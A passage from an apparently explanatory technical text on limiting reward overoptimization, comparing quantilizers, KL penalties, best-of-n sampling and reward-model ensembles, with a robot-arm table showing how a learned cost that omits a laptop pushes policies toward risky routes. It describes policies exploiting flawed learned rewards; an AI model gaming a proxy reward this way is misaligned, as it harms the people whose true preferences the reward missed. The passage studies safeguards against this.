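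In Gans's example, a quantilizer that uses the best half of responses gives response C 4 percent of the time and has an average acceptability of 0.88, higher than any in the table of KL penalties. One that uses the best 2 percent always gives response C. Kwa and colleagues prove a related result about picking at random among responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, average true usefulness returns to its starting level if the errors are heavy-tailed, but rises without limit if they are independent and sufficiently light-tailed. A very selective quantilizer would behave the same way.

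Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilizers as an alternative but do not test them. The closest evidence comes from best-of-n sampling, which makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward model's score for best-of-n responses peaked and then fell as n grew, so the top fraction a quantilizer samples from probably needs to be tuned as carefully as n.

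### Protecting a feature nobody listed

An ensemble of reward models, like a set of candidate cost functions, cannot protect a feature that all its members lack. Distance penalties, early stopping and quantilizers can protect such a feature because they limit how far the policy moves from a starting policy that may already account for it.

Suppose again that the person carrying the cup has the usual true weights and chooses noisily with β = 1. The learned cost omits closeness to the laptop, so it favours the straight route. Each method below starts from the person's mix of routes.

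| Method | How often the arm passes the laptop | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 5% | 15.3 |
| Quantilizer, best half | 9% | 15.3 |
| KL penalty of 2 units of cost per nat | 18% | 15.6 |
| Quantilizer, best tenth | 45% | 16.4 |
| KL penalty of 0.5 units per nat | 95% | 17.9 |
| Ensemble that lacks closeness, no other limit | 100% | 18 |

The quantilizer and the KL penalty work without information about the laptop because the person's choices already take it into account. None of the methods does better than the person, because the learned cost is wrong about the routes that matter most here.

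The protection is only as good as the starting policy. If the arm started from a policy that chose all three routes equally often, a quantilizer that used the best third would always send it past the laptop. A person who is usually too distracted to think about the laptop would be a poor starting point for the same reason. If the laptop stood in a far corner during the sessions, staying close to the demonstrated routes would take the cup past the laptop once someone moved it to the middle of the table. A penalty on unfamiliar states might not help, because every route is unfamiliar when the laptop is in a new place.
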